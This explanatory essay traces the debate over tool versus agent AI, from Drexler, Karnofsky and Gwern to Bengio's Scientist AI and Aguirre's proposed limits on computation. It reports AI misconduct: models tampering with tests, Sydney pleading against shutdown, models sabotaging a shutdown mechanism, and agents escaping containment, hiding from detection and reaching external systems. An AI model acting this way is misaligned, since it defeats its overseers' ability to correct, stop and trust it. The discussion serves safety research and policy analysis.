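In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed that general ability could come from a large collection of AI services, each performing a task that somebody has requested, rather than from a single system. Together the services could eventually do whatever people wanted from a superintelligent agent, because developing new services would itself be one of the services.

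He assumes that progress in AI gradually automates every task that people do. Developing AI consists of such tasks, so he argues that progress will automate AI development too, one task after another, and that each advance will speed up the next. This could be as fast as the self-improvement that Tallinn feared, but no program has to rewrite itself, because some programs help to make others.

For example, a hospital might ask for software that finds fractures in hand X-rays. One service interprets the request and asks whether the patients include children. A second suggests several designs, and others build and test them. Another, trained on what people have approved and disapproved of, predicts that doctors would object to a design that misses rare fractures. Once the hospital uses the software, other services monitor it, collect the doctors' complaints and prepare an upgrade. The finished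 software reads X-rays and contains nothing for developing AI. Developers can use the same process to improve the services that built it.

Drexler pointed to programs that were already searching for better neural-network designs and training algorithms in 2017. People still had to define what these programs searched through, and he expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time.

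Drexler used translation to argue that a service can contain extensive knowledge of the world and still be safe. A superhuman translator would benefit from a deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but each job only involves turning one text into another. If developers optimise the translator for both quality and efficiency, they penalise any computation it uses for something else. Drexler concluded that strong optimisation tends to restrict what a system does, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom had mostly treated it as a source of danger.

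Drexler also used Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal. People usually cite it to show that a highly intelligent machine could have terrible goals, but Drexler observed that the machine could equally have a small goal, such as finishing one translation. Staying in operation and acquiring resources are useful mainly for open-ended goals that concern the indefinite future, so a system with a bounded task has little reason to pursue them.

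The efficiency argument is weaker than it looks. Pressure to save computation removes waste, but it also favours an unintended solution when that solution needs less computation than the intended one. Thompson's circuit, for example, used only a few cells because it exploited effects that an engineer would have designed the circuit to avoid.

Some valuable tasks may also be hard to bound. A translation may take a few seconds, but running a company requires remembering past decisions, adjusting plans and recovering from setbacks for years. Drexler thought people could apply bounded services to such long-term problems. But something has to coordinate the services, and if another service does so with little supervision, the collection may behave like an agent even though none of its parts does. Drexler accepted that organisations and some high-level AI agents could be drawn towards instrumental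 goals, and he listed the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour as a subject for further study.

He acknowledged that services could also help people with bad intentions, lead to addictive applications and make dangerous agents easier to build. But he didn't expect anyone to gain much from building such agents, because services would already provide whatever the agents could offer. He also thought AI security services could restrain any that did appear. Commercial demand for agents has since been much stronger than he expected.

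Language models fit Drexler's account only partly. He thought the best way to get broad abilities was to combine well-focused ones, but developers now train one large model that can translate, write programs and answer medical questions. Developing a model is still separate from using it, though, and developers increasingly use AI to help with development. Drexler seems to have been right that AI can speed up its own development without a program that rewrites itself, but we can't infer from this whether the resulting models have goals.

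### How a text predictor can behave like an agent

Developers first train a language model to predict text. The model reads part of a document and gives a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Training then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to whatever did come next. The documents already exist, so the model can't improve its score by influencing anyone.

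But many documents are about people who want things. To predict White's next move in the record of a chess game, a model has to account for White trying to win. It then has to predict the reply from Black, who is also trying to win. The model does equally well whoever wins, so it can learn a lot about how players pursue a goal without sharing either player's goal.

A developer can turn these predictions into actions with very little extra software. She writes the opening of a document in which a competent assistant is booking a flight, and the model predicts the assistant's first command. Her software sends the command to a real website and adds the website's response to the document, and the model then predicts the next command. After a dozen rounds she has a ticket, although the model has only predicted text. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues,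 2025) explains that the goal here comes from the text, and the model produces what a person with that goal would presumably have written.

Gwern had thought the risk that a tool's internal planning might develop dangerous drives was mostly theoretical. He changed his mind, according to a passage in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, when he saw how well GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could imitate agents after training only on prediction. He also mentioned Decision Transformer, which deliberately uses prediction to imitate agents. Its developers trained it on records of past behaviour that included how much reward was still to come at each step. To get good play, a user enters a high reward, and the system predicts the moves of a player who would go on to earn it.

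Gwern went further in a 2021 comment on Karnofsky's essay. He thought agency was the default in any system of interesting intelligence and was hard to keep out. He compared it to Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program, which designers have accidentally given to systems as unlikely as a trading-card game. In his view, developers therefore couldn't assume that a system lacked agency just because they hadn't worked hard to add it.

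The comparison is a good warning about what a predictor can do, but it doesn't establish that a predictor has goals of its own. A card game that can run any program runs one only when somebody lays out the cards. Likewise, a model that can predict a ruthless negotiator acts ruthlessly only when it is given a text in which such a person would appear. This distinction is reassuring only if people control which texts the model receives, and a model that reads web pages while it works may receive instructions that a stranger wrote on one of them.

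### Simulators and conditional predictions

In *Simulators* (2022), a writer known as janus argues that the old categories of oracle, tool and agent don't fit a model like GPT-3. The essay compares the model to the laws of physics and the characters in its text to what happens under those laws. It calls the model a simulator and the characters simulacra. One model can simulate a patient teacher, a liar or an argument between the two, and the liar's aims belong to that character rather than to the model.

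This explains fairly well why the same model could seem helpful in one conversation and threatening in the next. It also means that one model can act as either Karnofsky's or Yudkowsky's system, since a user can ask for a character who only gives advice or for one who acts. But a simulated agent can still do harm if software carries out its commands. A simulated thief, for example, can empty a real bank account. The essay also mainly concerns models trained only to predict, whereas most people use models that have had further training.

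*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) examines how people might use a pure predictor safely. A user describes a situation, and the model predicts what would be observed in it. Someone who wants help with AI safety could ask for the text of an excellent paper on the subject from ten years in the future. The danger is that the model may treat an AI system as the probable author of such a good paper, and then predict what that system would write.

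Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the predictor forecasts that people will write 90 percent of future papers and AI systems will write 10 percent. One human paper in 1,000 is as good as the user wants, compared with one AI paper in 20. Among papers that good, the AI-written share is 0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.001), or about 85 percent. If a fifth of those AI systems would hide something harmful in their work, the user has about a 17 percent chance of getting a harmful paper, even though the predictor is accurate and has no goal of harming her.

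Hubinger and colleagues suggested asking a predictor only for work that capable people could have done, and describing situations in which powerful AI systems are unlikely to exist. These precautions reduce the danger but limit what the predictor can offer. For example, a user who wanted a cure that no person could find would have to abandon the precautions.

### The score in April 2023

In April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Ben West asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whose predictions had turned out better. JP Addison replied that "both were fairly wrong", because systems were very general but showed little agency.

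Oliver Habryka disagreed that the models lacked agency. He argued that they were predicting humans, who are highly agentic, and that many people had talked with Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, while it tried to persuade them not to shut it down. Addison replied that GPT-4 was agentic compared with a rock, but far less agentic than one would expect of a system that could pass the American law school admission test. Testers at ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, had apparently needed to coax it into doing things that a system with even rudimentary agency should have done.

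Daniel Kokotajlo said he would count himself very wrong if the most advanced general systems in five years were still basically autocomplete, unable to learn as they went or to take long series of actions without a person involved. He made an exception for the case where coordination to slow down agents was the reason. AI agents were taking long series of actions by 2026, well before the five years were up.

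In early 2023, GPT-4 had broad abilities but was poor at pursuing a goal over many steps, which supports Karnofsky's claim that a system can have broad abilities without being good at pursuing goals. But GPT-4 got most of its knowledge from people, who had pursued goals to acquire it. It is harder to say whether a system can go well beyond human knowledge without setting itself goals. Yudkowsky's example of the 20-move solution to the Rubik's Cube was about this kind of discovery.

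Another participant, RobertM, thought the distinction between tools and agents was irrelevant to safety. He argued that a system must be aiming at something if it produces better plans than people do for changing the world in specific ways, and that it hardly matters whether the system can also carry out those plans. This goes too far, because a system can work out how to reach a target without preferring that anyone reach it, as the predictor of chess games shows. RobertM's argument is stronger for systems that developers have trained to produce plans that work.

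### What training by reward adds

After training a model to predict text, developers usually train it further before selling it, first on examples of instructions and good responses, then using rewards based on scores from people or programs. Bengio and colleagues argue that a model of human text isn't goal-directed, but that this later training typically makes it so.

In programming, for example, a model that only predicts will continue a programmer's work as the programmer probably would have, which may include giving up after an hour. If developers instead reward the model whenever its program passes a set of tests, training strengthens whatever habits led to a pass, without anyone having to describe them in advance. These include persistence, checking its own work and sometimes tampering with the tests.

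Bengio and colleagues define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome in the environment to another, other things being equal. They contrast a classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities with one that counts one class twice as heavily, which they regard as a preference. If 30 percent of similar scans show a tumour, the first program reports 30 percent. If the second counts tumours double, its best report is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7), or about 46 percent.

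This definition seems too broad for the debate about oracles. The second program leans towards reporting tumours, but it doesn't try to cause them. Tallinn and Yudkowsky were worried about a system that would choose among actions in the world to bring about the outcome it preferred. A skewed score is different from such a system, though it might eventually help to produce one.

Everitt and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to measure goal-directedness separately from ability in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). In their tasks, a model gathers information, thinks a problem through and carries out a plan with simulated blocks. They first tested each model on the parts of a task, then used the results to estimate how well it would do on the whole task if it made full use of its abilities. They compared this estimate with what the model achieved. For example,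 a model that builds a 45-centimetre tower when its skills should allow a 50-centimetre one has not made full use of them. Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, and encouraging them in the instructions made only a moderate difference.

The study supports the view that ability and the pursuit of a goal are separate, since a model's success at a task didn't show how fully it was using its abilities. But the experimenters supplied every goal, so the tests measure how hard a model works at an assigned task and give little evidence about whether it has aims of its own. The models are also more than a year old, and developers have worked hard to make newer ones persist at tasks.

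A test of shutdown bears more directly on the old worry about instrumental goals. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter and colleagues gave models a series of simple math problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish, in up to 97 percent of runs. Some did so even when explicitly told not to. The wording and placement of the instructions made a large difference, so the highest figure isn't a general rate. The results can also be explained without a wish to survive, because a model rewarded in training for finishing tasks has a simpler reason to keep the computer on.

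Events outside such experiments support the same conclusion. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. Agents also coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyberattacks.

These systems had tools and had been trained with rewards, so their behavior isn't evidence that prediction alone leads to goals. The effects of prediction and rewards are also hard to separate. A model may have learned from human writing how people cheat, and from rewards that cheating works. Leaving out the rewards might therefore not be enough to build a capable system without goals.

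### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks, proposes removing both influences. His "Scientist AI" would explain and predict the world without trying to change it. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

In a 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe agency as depending on intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the range of things a system can do), each of which comes in degrees. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent and have goals, but has almost no affordances. They argue that removing any one of the three would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI system. Their proposed Scientist AI is meant to have great intelligence, no goals, and no affordances beyond calculating probabilities. They restrict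 both goals and affordances in case one restriction fails.

In this design, a world model produces theories that could explain the available data, and an inference machine uses them to answer questions. The system gives more weight to theories that fit the data better and have shorter descriptions. Each extra bit of description halves a theory's initial weight.

The doctor from the first section could use such a system to check a new drug. Suppose only two theories fit the trial results, and they fit equally well. The drug harms 1 percent of patients under the first theory and 40 percent under the second. The second theory takes three more bits to write down, so it gets an eighth of the weight of the first. The weights are then 8/9 and 1/9, and the system's estimate of the risk is 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 40, or about 5.3 percent. A system that adopted only the theory with more weight would report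 a risk of 1 percent. If later data are three times as likely under the second theory as under the first, the weights become 8/11 and 3/11, and the estimate rises to about 11.6 percent.

No computer could average over every possible theory, so a neural network would learn to approximate the result, partly from examples that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues argue that the calculation has one correct answer and that more computing power should bring the network closer to it. They expect greater power to make the system safer but agents more dangerous. They acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried the necessary methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than those of the leading AI companies.

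The system could avoid self-fulfilling predictions by answering as if it didn't exist or couldn't affect the rest of the world. This is close to the counterfactual oracle and, as with that design, the answer may stop being accurate once people act on it.

### Explaining claims without repeating them

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues developed the proposal into a formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). They think models acquire unwanted goals partly by imitating human drives and partly from rewards for pleasing people, and they propose a separate remedy for each.

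LawZero proposes to avoid imitation by changing what its system learns from. If 10,000 web pages claim that a herb cures migraine, an ordinary language model learns to repeat the claim. LawZero's system would instead record that the writers of those pages made the claim. It would treat the claim's truth as a separate, unobserved fact that might help explain why people made it, and would weigh that explanation against others, such as advertising. It would treat a threat or a plea the same way, as something a person wrote for a reason.

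The training should then reward the system for finding the facts behind a text rather than for continuing the text. It is uncertain whether it would do so in areas with few direct observations. Bengio and colleagues call this an assumption that needs testing, and they set requirements for converting documents but don't give a finished method.

To avoid the problem with rewards, training must never depend on what the system's answers cause. The developers fix the data before training begins. They may later add observations of what happened after an answer, but only as ordinary data for a new round of training. They also must not compare several versions of the system in use and keep the one that predicted best. This last restriction matters because Krueger and colleagues found that simple systems learned to exploit their influence when the training method selected whole systems by their results.

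A separate program would decide what to do with the predictions. If a question has more than one self-fulfilling answer, as with the bank in the previous section, the program would choose between them using criteria that people had written. The newspaper could tell the program to prefer the forecast that keeps depositors calm. Somebody would still have to choose which future to encourage, but people could inspect that choice.

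The same program would withhold answers that seem too dangerous. It would use the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if users receive each answer and if they don't. If releasing an answer raises the risk from 1 percent to 3 percent, for instance, the odds of harm roughly triple, and the program might print nothing.

### How rare is a dangerous predictor?

This filter relies on the predictor to report the risks honestly, so the main theorem in the 2026 paper sets an upper limit on the chance that training produces a predictor that doesn't. Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how well they do on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share of any group. The chance of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most *C* ×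 *R*. If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in any group, and training can multiply that share by at most 1,000, the chance is at most one in 1,000.

The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the safety case depends on whether *R* and *C* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because a serious catastrophe would require the predictor to give false but mutually consistent reassurances on many separate questions. They argue that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards a predictor for causing harm.

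The argument about *R* is persuasive if errors are independent. If a predictor has a 10 percent chance of wrongly calling each of 50 dangerous steps safe, its chance of making all 50 errors is 1 in 10^50. But a neural network could make all 50 errors for one reason, such as an internal rule that favours a particular outcome. The chance of all 50 errors then depends on how likely the network is to contain that rule, which can't be calculated from the number of errors. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a rule would still have to produce a rare pattern of answers, and that it would either show up in the system's written explanations or make its predictions worse. They admit that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words, which leaves part of the problem unsolved.

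LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The result covers a predictor that develops hidden goals, but not unintentional mistakes, misuse, or agents built on top of the system. It also measures harm by what a perfect reasoner would conclude from the available data, so the predictor would miss a danger that the data don't reveal, and the theorem wouldn't rule it out.

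LawZero's proposal is more specific than Karnofsky's tool proposal about how training could produce ability without goals, and it answers part of Tallinn's dilemma by aiming for a system that is general from the start. LawZero still has to show that the system works at a useful scale. In July 2026, it announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources that LawZero considers essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale (LawZero 2026). The Logic reports that LawZero's more modest immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models.

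A guardrail has to understand the plans it checks. Bengio and colleagues say a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it guards, so LawZero would have to keep up with companies free to train their systems by reward. Bengio and colleagues also describe how a user could turn a successful Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carrying out each answer and reporting back what happened. They propose using the system's own risk estimates to block dangerous requests, but add that technical measures can't solve the problem without laws and international agreements.

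## Why people turn tools into agents

Anyone with access to a good enough question-answerer could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do next and doing it. In the emails that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published, Tallinn called the software for this a "master" program and thought it would be trivial to write. It needs only a few lines:

```
repeat:
    action = ask_tool(goal, latest_data)
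    carry_out(action)
    latest_data = observe_results()
```

People can turn a tool into an agent without changing the tool itself. In Tallinn's example, a master program keeps asking an oracle which packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere. He thought somebody might connect such a program to an oracle, either deliberately or through a bug.

### Who would connect the loop?

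Karnofsky first answered that Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless the owner connects the car to it, which he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". When Tallinn asked again whether a short loop would make the tool an agent, he replied "Probably though not definitely". He doubted that a program limited to sending data could accomplish as much as a well-funded, able-bodied human. The usual reply is that humans worked out how to kill elephants and a superior intelligence would work out how to overpower humans. Karnofsky thought this reply was probably right.

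Tallinn then asked about competition. If several groups each had such a tool, they would be under pressure to improve their own tool's predictions, reduce the time it spent waiting for a person, and sabotage the other groups' tools. Karnofsky agreed but didn't think this mattered much, because he expected the first reckless owner to win.

He also thought that even a greedy owner had a good reason not to turn the tool into an agent. If he wanted to take over the world, he wrote, he would run the system until it found a plan that was fast and certain enough, then have it show him the plan. The last thing he would want was to let it rewrite itself beyond recognition and act on its own, since he might lose control of it. This is a good argument for an owner with a long lead, but one whose rivals are a day behind may not have time to read each plan.

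In 2012 Karnofsky proposed using security measures, rather than a theory of good goals, to stop reckless people from turning tools into agents, but he didn't say what the measures would be. Nobody can keep the code for this secret when it is only a four-line loop, so the measures would have to control access to powerful tools or to the computers that run them.

Careful people also turn tools into agents. Karnofsky told Tallinn in June 2011 that people don't connect software to something that acts "until they are very confident in the safety of doing so". The next year he described how they might gain that confidence, by dropping one step of human review at a time as each proved unnecessary. A company that lets its software book flights after a successful trial is following this process. But it may lower its standard for "very confident" if a competitor has already dropped the same step.

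### The time a person takes

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (first published in 2016 and revised since) that the pressure to turn tools into agents will prevail, because agents will beat tools commercially and will also become more intelligent. The commercial argument relies on a rule that the computer architect Gene Amdahl presented in 1967.

Suppose a share *p* of the time a job takes goes on work that somebody can speed up by a factor *s*, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then speeds up by

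S = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a bank's software takes an hour to assess a loan, and an officer takes another hour to check the assessment. The software takes up half the total time, so *p* is 0.5. Making the software ten times as fast makes the whole process only 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times as fast. As the software's speedup *s* grows, *p*/*s* approaches zero and the overall speedup S approaches 2, so no improvement to the software can more than double the pace while the officer still takes an hour.

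| Share of the original time that people take | Overall speed-up if the software is 10 times as fast | If it is 1,000 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

The pressure to remove the officer increases as the software gets faster. When she and the software each take an hour, removing her would cut the time from two hours to one. Once the software takes six minutes, removing her would cut the time from 66 minutes to six, making the process 11 times as fast. If the software takes 3.6 seconds, the process would be about 1,000 times as fast without her.

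Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, where a firm would be at a crippling disadvantage if a human accounted for half the delay in each decision. Trading firms therefore can't involve many people in these decisions, which also makes it hard for anyone to step in when something goes wrong. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, whose faulty trading software lost more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012.

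By the same formula, the argument is weak when human review takes up little of the total time. If a new drug takes five years to test and doctors spend two weeks reviewing the plan, removing the review saves less than 1 percent of the time. Cures are among the things people most want from a very capable system, and a tool would deliver them almost as quickly as an agent. Speed favours agents most in trading, driving and war, where a decision can become useless within seconds.

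Amdahl's rule also limits teams of machines with no person involved. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports an experiment that divided tasks among several language models in advance and compared their speed with that of a single model. Extra models barely sped up tasks whose steps had to be done in order, and even the most divisible tasks sped up by less than Amdahl's rule allows. A company that removes its reviewers may therefore find that another bottleneck limits its speed.

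### The work of directing an agent

People also spend time telling an agent what they want and correcting its mistakes. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies Amdahl's reasoning to this work. In the model, a task consists of *E* decisions, and a share *ν* of them are "novel", meaning that the agent can't guess what the person wants and has to be told. Checking the output, correcting errors and dividing the task into suitable pieces also take some effort per decision, which Liang writes as *c*_v, *c*_c and *c*_d. The total human effort is

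H = (*ν* + *c*_v + *c*_c + *c*_d) × *E*.

If the terms in brackets add up to 0.2, a task with 1,000 decisions takes 200 units of effort, and a task with 2,000 takes 400. Better agents reduce the terms, but while any of them stays above zero, doubling the number of decisions still doubles the human effort. In one of Liang's simulations, 30 percent of decisions were novel and the person spent 0.84 units of effort per decision. A more capable agent that caught most of its own errors reduced this to 0.36.

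Liang admits that the proportional relationship between agents' work and human attention is built into the assumptions. It could fail if software can check the results automatically, as it often can for a program with tests or a formal proof, or if the agent learns what the person wants during the task. Liang's model leaves out agents that pursue their own goals, which wouldn't need instructions. Within the model, a firm that wants ten times as much work from its agents has to find ten times as much human attention, improve the agents, or check less, which has no drawback at first.

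People have good reason to keep checking agents' work while agents are unreliable. If each step of a task succeeds 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, a 100-step task succeeds only 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, of the time. Liang calculates how often a person must check to keep the chance of success between checks above a chosen level. For 80 percent, a person must check every 22 steps, or every 223 steps if reliability rises to 99.9 percent per step. The need for frequent checks therefore falls quickly as agents improve, though in practice errors may not be independent.

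*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that effective oversight can be expensive and can undermine an agent's main selling point, its autonomy. It also warns that an emergency off-switch or an attempt to undo an agent's actions might not work, particularly if those actions are irreversible.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that keeping people involved can eventually worsen a system's results as well as slow it down. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which a human and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the computer's suggestions. By about 2007, Gwern writes, teams increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking the wrong square.

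Chess is an unusually favourable case for removing the human, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning, so the human never has to check whether a winning move ruins something else. A person who reviews a hospital's plans or the design of a town's bridge is there partly to notice when a plan meets its goal but does damage elsewhere. They can be useful for this even if they are a poor judge of which plan scores best.

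### Asking better questions

The other half of Gwern's argument is that a system can learn from far less data when it chooses what to find out next than when it receives a fixed supply.

Imagine a factory that has kept a sample from each of 1,000 consecutive batches of medicine. A pipe began to leak at some point, and every batch since then is contaminated, including the last. Its managers want to find the first contaminated batch.

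A system that chooses each test after seeing the last result tests batch 500 first. If that batch is contaminated, the leak began there or earlier, so the system tests batch 250 next. If batch 500 is clean, the system tests batch 750 instead. Each result rules out about half of the remaining possibilities. Since 2^10 is 1,024, ten tests are enough.

A plan that fixes all the tests in advance needs 999 tests to guarantee finding the batch where the leak began. A leak that began at batch 436 and one that began at batch 437 give different results only for batch 436, so a plan that doesn't test batch 436 can't tell them apart. For the same reason, the plan must test every other batch except the last, which is already known to be contaminated.

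The difference is much smaller if a rough answer will do. To find the right group of 100 batches, a fixed plan needs nine tests and an adaptive one needs four. Gwern cites a simple problem in which choosing examples adaptively reduces the number needed from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error.

Adaptive questions don't always help, either. Lecture notes from the University of Washington contrast searching for a threshold with searching for a needle in a haystack. If only one of the 1,000 batches is contaminated and each test covers one batch, a clean result rules out only that batch. No strategy then beats testing the batches one by one, in any order.

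The factory example doesn't require an agent. A tool like Karnofsky's can print "test batch 500", wait for a technician to type in the result and then print the next suggestion. Ten such exchanges might take an afternoon. But if a problem needs a million, nobody can approve each one, so the learning argument becomes a version of the speed argument.

Gwern's example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict moves in human games, then became superhuman by playing against itself. Programs that learn only from human records can have serious trouble with a "ladder", a long chase across the board. Good players don't start a ladder that is bound to fail, so the records contain few examples of how to respond to one. A tool that has learned only from records of sensible behaviour may therefore fail badly in an unusual situation. This is a safety argument for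 letting systems explore.

A system can learn by acting in a simulation and then work as a tool. AlphaGo explored by playing games inside a computer, where its moves affected nothing outside, and its developers could have used the finished program to show good moves to a human player. This approach is much harder without a good simulation, as Karnofsky pointed out about general intelligence in 2011.

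YouTube's recommender learned from real people. It predicted which video a user would watch next, until its engineers switched to a method that also accounted for each recommendation's later effects. According to a talk that Gwern cites, this was the largest improvement from a single launch in two years. The lead researcher explained, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". The change shows how much a company can gain from a system that learns from its influence on people. It also gave the system the kind of influence that worries people who distrust oracles, without adding any new means of acting on the world.

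Gwern admits that systems that learn by exploration are harder to build and can need much more computation to train, and calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

### An agent can always behave like a tool

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* also contains what it calls a "trivial proof" that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent that takes no action except to communicate is a tool, so an agent's options include everything a tool could do. The highest score among the agent's options therefore can't be lower than the highest score among the tool's, and it can be higher where acting helps.

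The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. A real agent has to learn when to act, and Gwern says the proof assumes the agent has enough data to do so and enough time for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses.

Suppose a tool answers 90 percent of questions correctly. An agent experiments on its first 100 questions and gets half of them right, then answers 92 percent of the rest correctly. Over 1,000 questions, the agent gets about 88 percent right, which is worse than the tool. Over 10,000 questions, it gets almost 92 percent right, which is better. A company with millions of customers will usually do better with the agent, while a doctor with one unusual patient may do better with the tool. The proof also allows for a tie, and Gwern accepts that a reader could agree with it and still think agents and tools are equally intelligent.

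The proof applies whether or not the score measures what people want. Giving a system more options can't lower the highest score it can reach, but the option with that score may be worse for people. Suppose a hospital scores its scheduling system by the number of patients it discharges each week. The tool's best schedule leads to 80 discharges. An agent that can issue discharge orders itself reaches 95 by sending home some patients who are still ill. The proof holds, because 95 is more than 80, but the patients would have been better off with the tool. The tool might also have suggested discharging them, but a doctor would have had a chance to reject the suggestion.

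The law can change which system a company prefers, even if the agent does the job better. If an agent saves a firm £100,000 a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of causing £20 million of damage, the expected damage is £200,000 a year. A firm that has to pay for the damage should buy the tool, but if other people bear the cost, it will probably buy the agent. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". The argument is therefore a reason to expect agents if nobody intervenes, but it doesn't settle whether anybody should intervene.

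### From chatbots to agents

ChatGPT could only write replies when OpenAI released it in November 2022. During 2023, the company added features that let it search the web and run code. In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of its Claude model that could operate a computer by moving the cursor, clicking and typing. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which used a web browser for its user. By that March, major companies were putting vast resources into autonomy and had informally named 2025 the "year of the agent", according to the physicist Anthony Aguirre in *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

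AI research assistants are an especially good example of why developers moved in this direction. A doctor might ask one to compare the treatments for a rare disease. The system searches for trials, opens a few papers, finds that one drug has two names and searches again under the other name. After perhaps 60 searches, it writes a report. The doctor sees only a question and an answer, but the system had to act to produce the answer, and each search depended on the results of the last. If she had to approve every search, at a minute each, she would spend an hour approving them.

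In 2012, Karnofsky allowed a tool to take a few pre-approved actions, such as querying Google. A research assistant that only reads public pages stays fairly close to that limit, although each query reveals something about the person asking.

Programming agents go further, since they change files and run commands. They commonly ask for permission before running a command, but many let the user turn off these requests for some or all commands. A programmer who has approved the same harmless command 50 times has good reason to stop checking it. Karnofsky described this step-by-step removal of review, but here each user decides when to take the step, often because the requests have become annoying. Gwern's prediction that people would take themselves out of the loop to save time seems right in this case.

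Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in July 2026 that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. One likely reason is that errors accumulate over long tasks, so an agent that performs each step well can still be too unreliable to work unsupervised. The slow progress doesn't count against Gwern, who didn't say when tools would become agents.

The people who built these agents work for large companies that test their systems and employ safety researchers, unlike the reckless programmer who seizes power in Karnofsky's picture. Even so, laboratories' own agents reached external computer systems in several incidents in 2026, and pauses in some of the laboratories' work followed. The incidents are evidence that ordinary commercial caution isn't enough. The pauses suggest that a company can hold back for a while despite competition, though pausing sacrifices much less than giving up agents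 for good.

### What building only tools would require

Aguirre argues that governments should stop companies from building AGI for now and direct them towards what he calls Tool AI. His definition differs from Karnofsky's because he breaks AGI down into autonomy, generality and intelligence, and considers a system most dangerous when it is high in all three. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, so it can count as a tool, as can a very capable general system that only answers questions. Systems with two of the three properties would still need careful management. Aguirre says a chainsaw can hurt people but isn't inherently unsafe in the way a pet tiger is.

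LawZero's Scientist AI and Drexler's services are designs for systems of roughly this kind, while Aguirre is mainly concerned with how to make companies choose them. He proposes several measures:

- Developers would report the computing power behind any model above 10^25 operations in total or 10^18 operations per second.
- The law would cap the total at 10^27 operations and the speed at 10^20 operations per second, and regulators could adjust both limits.
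- Developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems would face strict liability, which means they would have to pay for harm even if nobody proved them careless. Everyone responsible for the system would share the liability.
- Systems that are weak, narrow or passive could get a "safe harbour" from strict liability, as could those whose developers showed that they were safe and controllable.
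- Regulators would license systems in tiers, and developers of the most capable ones would have to give quantitative safety guarantees before starting work.

The liability rules are meant to change the calculation in the £20 million accident example by making the developer bear the cost, so that a passive system becomes the cheaper product to sell. The cap on speed would also reduce the advantage companies get from removing people. These measures seem a more practical response to Gwern than appealing to companies to be careful, because they change the incentives for all companies at once.

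Enforcement would rely on hardware. One company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Aguirre therefore thinks governments could verify the limits with help from a few firms. Chips could contain security features like those that disable a stolen phone. A chip might work only in an approved location, connect only to approved chips or need a new licence after a certain amount of computation. These are the debate's most concrete proposals for the security measures Karnofsky asked for in 2012.

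The limits would need updating to stay effective. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same happened to general systems, abilities that needed 10^27 operations at the start would need only about 10^25 after five years. Chips would also get cheaper, so the rules would gradually have to cover smaller clusters of computers. Aguirre says that a cap on computation might eventually become irrelevant and that governments would then have to regulate by risk or ability.

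Aguirre's plan also needs an international agreement. At a minimum, he writes, the United States and China would each have to decide not to build superintelligence, and then agree on how to verify that others weren't building it. He also endorses *A Narrow Path*, a stricter proposal that would put all the most advanced AI development under a single international body, but he thinks it would take even more political will. The campaign website Keep the Future Human describes his four main kinds of measures as "politically feasible and possible with today's technology". The hardware makes the claim about technology plausible, but political feasibility depends on governments that have so far had strong reasons to want their own companies to lead.

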